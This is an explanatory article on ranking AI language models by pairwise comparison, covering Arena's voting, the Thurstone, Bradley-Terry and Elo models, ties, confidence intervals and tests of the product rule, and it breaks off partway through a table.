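# Pairwise comparison and utility-style ranking of AI systems, and their validity as measurement

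## What does it mean to measure an AI system by comparing outputs in pairs?

Pairwise comparison is a way of measuring things by giving a judge two at a time and asking which is better or which the judge prefers. Some versions allow ties. A statistician can use many such choices to give each item a score and rank the items. Psychologists have used the method since the 1920s, on material as different as lifted weights and opinions about capital punishment. Since 2023 it has also become a standard way of ranking large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

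The best-known ranking of this kind comes from Arena, a public website where anyone can put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. (The site began as Chatbot Arena and later went by the name LMArena.)

### One vote on Arena

Suppose a tenant wants help writing to her landlord about a broken boiler. She types her request, or prompt, into Arena's "battle mode". Arena passes the prompt to two models and shows her both answers without naming the models. One answer might be four plain sentences, and the other a full page with headings and a list of a tenant's legal rights. In *How It Works*, Arena instructs users to decide which answer best fits their needs and gives no further criterion, so she can value brevity, thoroughness, tone or anything else. She picks the short letter, and Arena then shows her the names of the two models.

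The order of those last two steps matters because a voter who knew that one answer came from a famous company might favour it for that reason. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are still anonymous count towards the ranking. Arena leaves out votes from its side-by-side mode, in which users choose two models by name. If the tenant carries on in the same chat after voting, the site draws a new pair of models for her next battle.

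A single Arena battle provides very little information. It shows that one user, on one prompt, preferred one model's answer to another's. It doesn't show why, how strongly, or whether either answer was good. A ranking therefore needs a great many votes. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000, and typically more, before it appears on the public list.

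### Other judges, and another kind of item

Pairwise comparison is also used with judges who are not casual volunteers. AI developers pay raters to compare pairs of answers, then use their choices to train a model to give the kind of answers they favour. A hospital might ask a panel of doctors to compare pairs of answers from two systems to find out which gives better medical advice. Increasingly, the judge is a language model, which receives the prompt and both answers and must pick a winner. This is much cheaper than hiring people. LMSYS, the research group that built Arena, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to evaluate its own chatbot, Vicuna, before it turned to human voters.

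In all of these cases the items compared are outputs, and the score goes to the system that produced them. Researchers have also used the method with the AI system making the choices. They describe two outcomes to a model, for instance that it receives a sum of money or that a stranger recovers from an illness, and ask which it would rather see happen. After many such questions they fit a number to each outcome and call the result the model's utility function. The arithmetic is much the same as Arena's, but these utilities are supposed to describe the model that makes the choices, whereas Arena's scores are supposed to describe the models that people judge.

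### Why compare at all?

Some tasks can be scored without comparing outputs. A multiple-choice exam has an answer key, so the natural score is the share of questions a model gets right. Most tests of AI systems have been benchmarks like this, fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of marking them. There is no answer key for a letter to a landlord, a summary of a meeting or a short story. Many different answers would be acceptable, so someone has to judge them.

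The obvious alternative is to have people mark each answer out of ten. The trouble is that they use the scale differently. Take two judges who agree that answer A is better than answer B. The lenient one would give A a 9 and B an 8, while the strict one would give A a 5 and B a 4. If the lenient judge happens to mark only B and the strict judge only A, then B comes out three points ahead, although both judges think it is the worse answer. Show each judge both answers and ask for the better one, and A wins twice. Comparison removes the differences in severity, because each judge's private standard applies equally to both items. (It doesn't follow that people compare more consistently than they rate. That is an empirical matter.)

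LMSYS (2024) gave two further reasons, only one of which concerns comparison. The other is that most benchmarks for language models are static, and developers train their models on much of the text available on the internet. The test questions can therefore end up in the training data, so a high score may reflect memorization. A continuous stream of new prompts from real people avoids much of this problem. This is a good argument for live testing, but it would apply equally well if users scored single answers out of ten.

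The other reason was practical. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post that launched the site, said that the GPT-4 pipeline lacked scalable and incremental ratings. New models appear all the time, and a ranking has to add each one without rerunning all the earlier evaluations. With pairwise scores, a new model can be compared with some of the existing models and ranked relative to all of them.

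Pairwise comparison gives up a fixed standard. A score built from comparisons only places a model relative to the others in the pool, so a rating of 1,500 has no meaning on its own, unlike 80% on an exam. If every model improved by the same amount, voters would split their votes as before and no score would change.

### From lifted weights to chatbots

Measurement by pairwise comparison dates from 1927, when the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone published the law of comparative judgment. He started from the observation that the same object does not make quite the same impression every time, so a person who lifts two weights of nearly equal mass will sometimes call the lighter one heavier. He reasoned that the more often people confuse two items, the closer together the items must lie on the scale of perceived heaviness, and that the distances can be calculated from the proportions of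 these mistakes. He soon applied the same reasoning to attitudes, for example by having people judge which of two statements about capital punishment was more favourable. An experimenter can put weights on a balance to see how perceived heaviness relates to physical weight, but there is no equivalent physical measurement for attitudes or for the quality of a chatbot's answer.

In a 1929 paper, the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo asked how to rate the players in a chess tournament that had stopped before everyone had played everyone else. He gave each player a strength, choosing the values that best explained the results of the games played. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at an equivalent model in 1952, for experiments in which people compare items in pairs. It became known as the Bradley-Terry model, and Zermelo went uncredited for some time. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master,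 later devised the ratings that chess federations adopted from 1960 onwards. A player's Elo rating goes up or down after every game according to the result and the opponent's strength.

LMSYS used the Elo rating system when it launched Arena in spring 2023 with a handful of open-source models, and noted that Anthropic had already used Elo in a paper on language models. Arena has since switched to the Bradley-Terry model, in which the odds of a win depend only on the difference between the two systems' scores.

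Arena's position is similar to that of Zermelo's unfinished tournament. In late November 2026 its text ranking held 427 models, which makes 90,951 possible pairs. Its roughly nine million votes average about a hundred per pair, but Arena cannot spread them evenly because it retires old models as new ones arrive. ChatGLM 6B, an early model near the bottom of the list, has probably rarely, if ever, faced the systems now at the top. The ranking still places them on one scale through the chains of opponents that connect them.

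### Arena as an institution

Users had cast 9,241,799 votes on text models, according to the leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on November 22. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 1,527, followed by its Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was fifteenth with 1,493. These gaps are small. On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, so a 7-point lead corresponds to winning about 51 comparisons in 100, ignoring ties, and the 34 points between first and fifteenth place correspond to about 55. In January 2026 the company, then called LMArena, reported 50 million votes since the previous May across text, images, video, web search and other formats.

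Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a sizeable business. HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported in October that investors had valued the company at $3.1 billion, up from the $1.7 billion that Reuters reported in January. Arena also said that its annualised revenue had passed $100 million. Users vote for free, and the revenue comes from a paid service, launched in September 2025, that gives AI developers and other companies detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) added that this income depends on how much customers use the service and does not recur automatically. Arena therefore earns some of its revenue from the companies whose models it ranks. Those companies may also test several unreleased versions of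 a model on the site under code names and receive the results privately.

The rankings matter to people who don't vote. The Next Web (2026) reported that developers consult them before releases and product decisions. LMArena has told its voters that their preferences have already changed how developers train models and which models they release. The company has an interest in saying so, but developers probably wouldn't pay for its analyses if they didn't act on them. It is important to know what the points measure when a few of them can affect which model a company ships.

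### What the numbers could mean

In economics and psychology, a *utility* is a number attached to an option so that preferred options get higher numbers. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water could have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, but 100, 2 and 1 would fit this definition equally well. Whether the numbers mean anything beyond the order depends on the theory behind them and on the kind of choices the person made. Arena's scores could also be read as utilities if we treated its millions of voters as a single chooser.

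The tea drinker's numbers form an *ordinal scale*, on which only the order is meaningful. Finishing places in a race are also ordinal, since the winner may have beaten the runner-up by a second or a minute. On an *interval scale*, the sizes of the differences are meaningful too. For example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Gemini 4 Carbon is 7 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, which is 8 points ahead of Gemini 4 Neon. These scores rank Carbon above Argon and Argon above Neon, but we can conclude that the two gaps are about equally large only if Arena's scale is an interval scale.

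*Reliability* is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms three times in a row is reliable, even if the person on it weighs 67. Arena's ranking is reliable to the extent that a second batch of votes, of the same size and from similar users, would put the models in the same order.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the attribute it is said to measure. A construct is an attribute, such as intelligence or helpfulness, that researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from something they can observe. For example, counting the books on someone's shelves gives a very reliable number, but a doubtful measure of how well read that person is. More data, such as a second count of the books, will not settle whether a score is valid.

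Arena heads its text ranking with the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" The votes record which answers visitors preferred, so to answer the question with them, we have to assume that the visitors' prompts resemble everyday chat and that their preferences track what makes a chat partner good. Readers often take the ranking as a list of the most capable models. On the November list, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 sits one point below Claude Opus 4.6, an older and cheaper model from the same company. This shows only that visitors to the site liked the two about equally on the prompts they happened to bring, but someone who reads the scores as general capability would have to conclude that Anthropic had made no progress between the two models.

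Suppose a hundred people ask two models about the safe dose of a medicine. One model gives the right dose in a single dry line. The other gives a wrong dose in a warm, well-organised answer, and sixty people, who have no means of checking, vote for it. A ranking that puts the second model first summarises the votes correctly, and another million votes from similar people would make its score more precise. The ranking would be a sound measure of which answers people like, but anyone who used it to choose a source of medical advice would pick the wrong model.

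## How are votes turned into a score?

Arena starts with a list of votes, each recording two AI models and a winner. The simplest score, the share of its votes a model won, would reward models for facing weak opponents. The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry statistical models account for opponents' strength by giving each AI model one score and using a formula to turn the gap between two scores into a probability that one model beats the other. A computer then searches for the scores that best fit the votes.

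### From impressions to win rates

Thurstone's observation that the same object makes a slightly different impression each time leads almost directly to a formula. Suppose that model A's answers make an impression on a judge that varies around an average of $s_A$, that B's vary around $s_B$, and that the judge always picks whichever answer seems better at that moment. If both impressions follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the difference between them does too. Its average is $s_A - s_B$ and its variance is

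$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

Here $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations of the two impressions, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. A wins when the difference is positive.

Choices alone can't pin down all of these quantities for every item, so Thurstone set out a series of simpler cases. In the simplest, Case V, every item has the same standard deviation and there is no correlation. The standard deviation then only sets the unit of measurement. We can choose units in which the difference has a standard deviation of 1, and the formula becomes

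$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi(s_A - s_B)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of the bell curve that lies below $x$. Equal scores give a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 1 gives 84%.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a positive strength, $\gamma$, and makes the chances of winning proportional to the strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_A + \gamma_B}$$

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 2 in 60% of comparisons. If we take the logarithm of each strength as its score, $u = \ln\gamma$, the same formula reads

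$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

This is the logistic curve, and the log-odds of a win are now equal to the gap between the scores.

The Bradley-Terry formula also follows from Thurstone's account of impressions if the noise has a different shape. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in which each impression is the item's score plus noise from a Gumbel distribution, which is similar to a bell curve but lopsided. The difference between two such impressions follows a logistic distribution, which gives exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry model therefore differ only in the curve that links the score gap to the win probability.

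The curves are also hard to tell apart. Say A beats B in 60 of 100 votes and B beats C in 70 of 100, and nobody has compared A with C. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds multiply, so A's odds of beating C are 1.5 times 2.33, or 3.5, which means A should win 77.8% of the time. Thurstone's curve gives 78.2%. Detecting that difference would take tens of thousands of votes on that one pair. The predictions differ noticeably only for lopsided pairs. If A beat B 90% of the time and B beat C 90% of the time, A would beat C in 98.8% of votes under Bradley-Terry and 99.5% under Thurstone.

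Most AI rankings use the logistic curve, partly because it is easier to compute. Fang and colleagues also mention a more principled reason. Among the sets of win probabilities that match a given average win rate for each item, the Bradley-Terry set has the highest entropy, so it adds the least information beyond those averages. This is a reason to use the logistic curve by default, but not evidence that judges' votes follow it. The choice of curve also affects the distances between scores, even where the order stays the same.

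### The Elo scale

The Elo scale stretches Bradley-Terry scores so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Each unit of $u$ becomes $400/\ln 10$, or about 174 points, and the win probability for ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$ is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

The gap in points between two systems is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. A won 60 of 100 votes against B, which gives odds of 1.5 and a lead of about 70 points. B won 70 of 100 against C, which gives a lead of about 147 points. These gaps add up, so A leads C by about 218 points, and putting 218 back into the formula again gives A a 77.8% chance of beating C.

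| Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 30 | 54.3% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

By these win rates, the top models on a real leaderboard are closely matched. On September 7, 2026, Claude Fable 5 was first among text models on Arena with 1,507 points and Claude Opus 4.6 was second with 1,505, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家. A 2-point lead means Fable 5 would win about 503 of every 1,000 battles between them. By the middle of November, the scores at the top had spread out a little. A Google model led with 1,526 points and an Anthropic model was eleventh with 1,496, which means the leader would win about 54 battles in 100 between them. The model in 300th place had 1,288 points and would still be expected to win about one battle in five against the leader.

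### Finding the scores that fit

With three items in a chain, we could calculate the gaps directly from the votes, because there were two gaps and two pairs. Once people vote on A and C as well, the three results are usually slightly inconsistent. Suppose A beats C in 70 of 100 votes, rather than the 78 that the other two results imply. No set of scores reproduces 60, 70 and 70 exactly, so the fit has to be a compromise between them.

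The usual method is maximum likelihood. For any trial set of scores, the formula gives the probability of each vote, and multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole record:

$$L = \prod_{i<j} p_{ij}^{\,w_{ij}}\; p_{ji}^{\,w_{ji}}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ and $w_{ij}$ is the number of times it did. The best scores are those that make $L$ as large as possible. In practice, software maximises the logarithm of $L$, which turns the product into a sum. This function has a single peak, so a program that keeps moving uphill can't get stuck on a lower one.

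Zermelo's own procedure still works. Start by giving every item a strength of 1. Then replace each strength with

$$\gamma_i \leftarrow \frac{W_i}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(\gamma_i + \gamma_j)}$$

where $W_i$ is the item's total number of wins and $n_{ij}$ is the number of times it met item $j$. A has 130 wins, B has 110 and C has 60, so the first round gives strengths of 1.30, 1.10 and 0.60. The second gives about 1.38, 1.09 and 0.54. After enough rounds the strengths settle, with A 49 points ahead of B and 172 ahead of C. The fitted win rates are 57% for A over B, 67% for B over C and 73% for A over C.

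None of these matches the votes exactly, but the totals do. A's expected wins are 57 against B and 73 against C, for a total of 130, which is the number it actually won. Expected and actual totals match for every item in any Bradley-Terry model fitted by maximum likelihood. When every pair has met equally often, ordering items by score therefore gives the same ranking as ordering them by total wins, which links the method to the Borda count.

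Votes can't determine the overall level of the scores. Every formula above uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every model would leave all the predictions unchanged. Statisticians therefore fix one score or require all the scores to sum to zero.

The comparisons also have to connect all the items. If half of the models had been compared only with each other on Japanese prompts, and the other half only with each other on English prompts, we could raise every score in the Japanese half by 500 points without changing the probability of any vote. We therefore couldn't use the data to tell how the two halves compare.

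Even a connected set of comparisons can fail to give usable scores. A model that has won every battle has no finite best score, because a higher one always fits its record slightly better. Fang and colleagues cite a 1957 result by L. R. Ford showing that finite best scores exist exactly when, however we split the items into two groups, at least one item in each group has beaten an item in the other. This condition usually holds with thousands of votes per model, but it can easily fail when a small panel of doctors compares two or three systems. A small penalty on extreme scores is one way to keep them finite.

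The Bradley-Terry model describes the win rates of all 90,951 possible pairs on Arena with only 426 free numbers, so it must get some pairs wrong if the real win rates don't follow the product rule.

### Confidence intervals and tied ranks

A second batch of votes would give slightly different scores, so Arena prints a margin beside each score, such as 1,526±10, to show a 95% confidence interval. If Arena collected votes many times from the same kind of visitors, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the score that unlimited votes would give.

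For a model that wins about half its battles, the 95% margin of error on its win rate is roughly 98 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of votes, so halving the margin takes four times as many votes. Near the middle of the curve, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points. In mid-November the leading model had 4,273 votes, which gives a margin of about 1.5 percentage points, or 10 rating points, the same margin Arena reported. A model with 1,000 votes, the minimum for a place on the list, would have a margin of about 22 rating points.

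Arena used to calculate its intervals with the bootstrap. This method draws a new set of votes at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and refits the scores. It does this many times to see how much the scores move. LMArena explained when it released its current code that the software uses a direct formula instead. This works because, with enough data, the errors in the fitted scores follow a bell curve whose width depends on how sharply the likelihood peaks. Both methods measure only random variation in the votes, so the intervals would be just as narrow if voters systematically favoured long answers.

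These margins make many places on the list uncertain. LMArena (2025) introduced a "rank spread" for each model alongside its rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of rivals whose entire intervals lie above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of rivals whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. In mid-November the leader's interval ran from 1,516 to 1,536. Only the second and third models had intervals that reached above 1,516, so the leader's rank spread was 1 to 3.

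More votes usually mean a narrower spread. A Google model in 21st place had 132,181 votes and a spread of 13th to 31st. Three places below it, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot had 3,995 votes and could have been anywhere from 9th to 50th.

Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is a generous definition. The fourth model in mid-November had 1,507±6 points and a spread of 3 to 10. It counts as tied with the leader because both spreads include third place, although their confidence intervals don't overlap. Two models can differ even if their intervals overlap, because both scores are unlikely to be off by their full margins in opposite directions. The sixth model had 1,503±3 and the ninth 1,497±4. If their errors are independent, the margin on the 6-point gap is about 5, the square root of 3² plus 4², so the sixth model is probably better liked. But a list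 of hundreds of models contains so many pairs that some will look different by chance.

### What to do with ties

Arena's voters can call a battle a tie, and they often do. In the version of the November ranking that Arena publishes without ties, the leading models have about a quarter fewer votes. Neither Thurstone's formula nor the Bradley-Terry formula gives any probability to a tie, so whoever computes the scores has to decide what to do with these votes.

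Ties can be discarded or counted as half a win for each side. The choice changes the gaps between ratings. Suppose A has 40 wins against B, 30 losses and 30 ties. Without the ties, A won 57% of the battles and leads by 50 rating points. With ties as half wins, A's score is 55% and its lead is 35 points. Likewise, the first model on Arena led the tenth by 29 points with ties and 36 without them. When a ranking counts ties as half wins, the percentages in the table above mean wins plus half the ties.

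Half wins are convenient, but they don't tell us how often to expect a tie. Two extensions of Bradley-Terry do. P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper proposed in 1967 that a judge declares a tie whenever the difference between two impressions is too small to notice. This adds one number, $\theta$, which is 1 if judges never tie and grows as they tie more often:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_A + \theta\gamma_B} \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \frac{\gamma_B}{\theta\gamma_A + \gamma_B}$$

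The remaining probability goes to a tie. Roger Davidson's model of 1970 instead makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\gamma_A\gamma_B}}{\gamma_A + \gamma_B + \nu\sqrt{\gamma_A\gamma_B}}$$

In Davidson's version, but not in Rao and Kupper's, the odds of A over B among votes that pick a winner are $\gamma_A$ to $\gamma_B$, as in the original model.

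Both formulas predict fewer ties as the gap in strength grows, but at different rates. If we set $\theta$ and $\nu$ so that evenly matched models tie a quarter of the time, then when one model is ten times as strong as the other, Rao and Kupper's formula predicts ties in 9% of battles and Davidson's in 16%. A statistician can check these predictions against the votes, which isn't possible when ties are counted as half wins.

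Both formulas use one tie setting for the whole ranking, so the expected tie rate depends only on the gap in strength. But pairs with the same gap may tie at different rates. Two models from the same company might give nearly identical answers and tie very often, while two equally popular models with opposite styles might rarely tie. At the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Ameli and colleagues presented a framework for ranking chatbots that lets the tie setting vary from pair to pair. They calculated each pair's setting from a few numbers per model to avoid estimating a separate number for every pair. Letting the setting vary fitted Arena's votes substantially better.

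Ameli and colleagues also restored the correlations that Thurstone's Case V leaves out, and used them to group models into tiers. But votes depend only on the variance of the *difference* between two impressions, so adding the same amount to every variance and covariance leaves the predictions unchanged. The team therefore had to impose extra constraints to get a single answer, much as an ordinary fit has to hold one score fixed. The estimated correlations depend partly on those constraints, so they are less secure than the win rates.

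### When some pairs meet more often

Arena has often had good reasons to show some models more than others. Under an earlier policy, LMArena gave a new model a sampling weight of 5 until it had 3,000 votes, so new models got scores sooner. It gave the top ten models a weight of 3 to improve visitors' experience by showing them better answers, and gave most others a weight of 1.

If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, uneven sampling would make some scores more precise than others but wouldn't bias them. When the model is only approximately right, the fit is a compromise between the observed win rates, and pairs with more votes have more influence on it. In the three-item example, the win rates were 60%, 70% and 70%, and each pair met 100 times. If A meets C 300 times instead and all the win rates stay the same, the fit moves closer to the A–C result. A's lead over C falls from 172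 points to 158, and its lead over B falls from 49 to 42.

The standard correction weights each vote in inverse proportion to the chance of drawing its pair. In the example, each A–C vote would count a third as much as the others, which would restore the original scores. Arena states that its reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however it sets the sampling probabilities. Scores are only unbiased relative to a chosen mix of pairs, and the weights in the example recover the scores we would get if every pair met equally often. That is a sensible convention, but a user who only cares about the best twenty models might prefer to give battles among those twenty more weight. The correction also makes the scores less precise, because a few votes on a rare pair can have a large influence.

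Arena corrects for some other influences by adding terms to the formula. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same organisation as the one that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the log-odds, alongside the gap between the two scores. The fit then estimates these effects separately from the models' scores, much as football ratings can separate home advantage from a team's strength.

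### Updating after every vote

Instead of fitting all the games at once, Elo's chess system adjusts both players' ratings after each one:

$$R_A' = R_A + k\,(S - p)$$

$S$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and one half for a draw, $p$ is the result predicted from the current ratings, and $k$ controls the size of the steps. With $k = 32$, a model rated 1,400 that beats one rated 1,600 gains 24 points, because its predicted chance of winning was 24%. If the higher-rated model had won, it would have gained 8 points and the other would have lost 8.

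This is closely related to the Bradley-Terry fit. The term $S - p$ is proportional to the gradient of a single vote's log-likelihood, so each Elo update is a small step that raises the log-likelihood of that vote alone. The order of the votes therefore matters. If models A and B both start at 1,500 and A wins the first battle, A rises to 1,516 and B falls to 1,484. If B wins the second, the result is a slight upset and moves each rating by a little more than 17 points, so B ends up about 3 points ahead. If B had won first and A second, A would be ahead. A Bradley-Terry fit rates the two models equally in either case.

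*Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) uses the term "online scores" for scores that change after every vote. It describes this constant change as both the benefit and the drawback of such scores, because they adapt when the items change but never settle on a final value. Adapting is useful for rating chess players, who improve and decline. A released version of an AI model usually stays the same, so there is little reason to give last week's votes more influence than last month's.

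### Four methods on the same votes

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) tests how much the choice of method matters in practice. It compares Elo and Bradley-Terry with Glicko and a Markov-chain method. Glicko refines Elo by tracking how uncertain each rating is and moving uncertain ratings further. In the Markov-chain method, imaginary walkers step from model to model. For each battle, a walker goes to the winner with a fixed probability, here 80%, and the models where walkers spend the most time rank highest.

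The human votes came from two datasets. The Arena set covers 57 models and 244,978 battles, spread very unevenly, from 954 to 30,416 per model. SLAM is a controlled comparison of 11 models with 2,858 battles, just over 500 per model.

The researchers first tested whether each ranking kept the order that the votes implied. They took sets of three models in which the first beat the second in most votes and the second beat the third, and counted how often the final ranking had them in that order. Second, they fitted each method to three quarters of the votes and predicted the rest. They measured success with an F1 score, which reaches 1 when the predicted and actual numbers of wins agree for every pair. Finally, they varied each method's settings to see how much the results changed.

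| | Elo | Bradley-Terry | Glicko | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order kept, Arena | 68.2% | 77.3% | 56.5% | 51.4% |
| Order kept, SLAM | 52.5% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| F1 score, Arena | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| F1 score, SLAM | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Effect of settings | Large | None to set | Small | Moderate |

On SLAM, where every model had about the same number of battles, the methods predicted equally well and their rankings were close to an ordering by win rate. On Arena, the rankings differed more. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.94 between Elo and Bradley-Terry and 0.74 between Elo and the Markov chain.

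Daynauth and colleagues advise against Elo because it is unstable, even though it predicted Arena's votes best. A common way to reduce Elo's dependence on the order of votes is to shuffle them many times and combine the results, but two separate runs of 10,000 shuffles on SLAM still ranked the same two models in opposite orders. They recommend Bradley-Terry for small or evenly spread sets of votes and Glicko for large, uneven ones, because Glicko gives less weight to a high rating that comes from only a few battles.

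The advice about uneven data rests partly on Bradley-Terry's low F1 score on Arena, which is puzzling. Elo and Bradley-Terry use the same curve to turn ratings into win rates, and Bradley-Terry chooses the ratings that make the past votes most probable, so it should predict a random sample of the remaining votes about as well as Elo does. Daynauth and colleagues suggest that it overestimates strong models such as GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. But an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit reproduces each model's total number of wins, so it can't overestimate a frequent winner overall, and more than 16,000 battles is plenty of data. The low score may therefore come from how they fitted the model or measured its success. The evidence against Elo is stronger, because anyone can show with two models and two votes that its ratings depend on the order of the votes.

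## Can one number per model predict every head-to-head result?

In Arena's votes up to August 2024, users picked a winner in 7,797 battles between Meta's Llama 3 70B and the smaller Llama 3 8B. The larger model won 64.7% of them. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) calculates an expected win rate of 60.3% from the two models' results against the same other models. These rates correspond to Elo leads of about 105 and 73 points, and a ranking that gives each model one score can't match both. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the margin of error on nearly 8,000 votes is only about one percentage point.

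### The product rule and Luce's choice axiom

In the Bradley-Terry model, A's odds of beating C equal its odds of beating B multiplied by B's odds of beating C. This is the product rule. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, write it in terms of win rates around a loop of three items:

$$P_{AB}\,P_{BC}\,P_{CA} = P_{BA}\,P_{CB}\,P_{AC}$$

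where $P_{AB}$ is the probability that A beats B. Going around the loop in either direction must give the same product. The same condition applies to longer loops, and Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that one score per item can reproduce a connected set of win rates exactly if, and only if, every loop satisfies it.

The product rule is much stricter than transitivity, which only requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. If A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 70%, transitivity allows any win rate above 50% for A over C, while the product rule requires a win rate of 77.8%.

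In 1959 the American psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a broader principle, which covers choices among any number of options. Let $M$ be a menu of options and $M'$ a smaller menu taken from it that still includes A. Luce's choice axiom requires that

$$P(A \text{ from } M) = P(A \text{ from } M') \times P(M' \text{ from } M)$$

where the last term is the chance that a choice from the full menu falls on something in the smaller one. Suppose voters who see three answers choose A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. If we take C away, A must win 50 out of every 80 votes, or 62.5%. The odds of A over B are 5 to 3 whether or not C is on the menu.

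Arena's votes can't test this axiom directly because voters see only two answers at a time. The only smaller menu that includes A is then A alone, which reduces the equation to A's share equaling itself. The votes can test the product rule, and because that rule follows from the axiom, votes that break it are evidence against both. If the votes obey the rule, we still don't know how people would vote if a third answer appeared.

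Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, found a similar difference between choices from pairs and choices from triples. Several kinds of independent noise in people's impressions produce exactly the Bradley-Terry win rates for pairs, but only Gumbel noise also satisfies Luce's axiom when people choose among three options.

### Two recordings and two buses

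Gérard Debreu published a counterexample to Luce's axiom in 1960. Suppose a listener is equally likely to choose a symphony or a string quartet, and doesn't care which of two recordings of the symphony she hears. If we offer her the quartet and both recordings, we would expect her to still choose the quartet about half the time, but the axiom implies that she chooses it only a third of the time.

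Later writers replaced the recordings with a red bus and a blue bus. In *Nested logit models*, Bierlaire works out the numbers for a commuter whose car and bus take equally long. Adding a second bus that differs only in colour cuts the car's predicted share from a half to a third.

In both stories, every pair of options splits evenly, so the product rule holds. The axiom fails only when all three options are offered together. The product rule can fail for pairs too when the copies are not quite identical. Suppose two letters to a landlord are the same except that the second misspells "boiler", and half of all voters prefer a completely different letter to either of them. The product rule then implies that the two versions are evenly matched, but nearly everyone who sees them side by side will choose the one without the mistake.

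Thurstone's model explains why. A vote depends on the difference between two impressions, and anything that raises or lowers both impressions together cancels out. A voter who dislikes the letter's formal tone will dislike it in both versions. If each impression has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the correlation between them is $\rho$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_A - s_B}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

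As $\rho$ rises, the denominator shrinks, so the same gap in scores produces a more lopsided vote. A gap that gives A 60% of the votes when the impressions are uncorrelated gives it 69% when their correlation is 0.75.

Yellott shows that if the noise is equally correlated for every pair of models, the correlation only changes the unit of the scores, so one score per model still works. One score per model fails when some pairs are more strongly correlated than others, as we would expect if some models are near-copies. Recent theory often ignores such differences. For instance, *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) assumes independent noise for every item.

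### A test on 1.8 million votes

Language models come in families of near-copies, so Bakshi and colleagues checked whether the product rule fails within those families. Their main dataset was a public log of 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast from April 2023 to August 2024. Before using any votes, they used public names and model cards to tag every pair as two versions of the same model, two sizes from the same generation, models from different generations of the same lab, or unrelated.

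They then added one number to the Bradley-Terry formula for each kind of relation:

$$\text{log-odds of A over B} = k\,(s_A - s_B)$$

They call $k$ *decisiveness* and set it to 1 for unrelated pairs. If $k$ is above 1, votes between the two models are more lopsided than their scores imply. When $k$ is 1.37, an expected win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%.

| Relation | Example | Pairs, 2024 | $k$, 2024 | $k$, 2025 |
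|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | GPT-4 of March and June 2023 | 17 | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| Sizes in one generation | Llama 3 70B and 8B | 49 | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Same lab, other generation | Llama 3 70B and Llama 2 70B | 119 | 1.12 | 1.17 |

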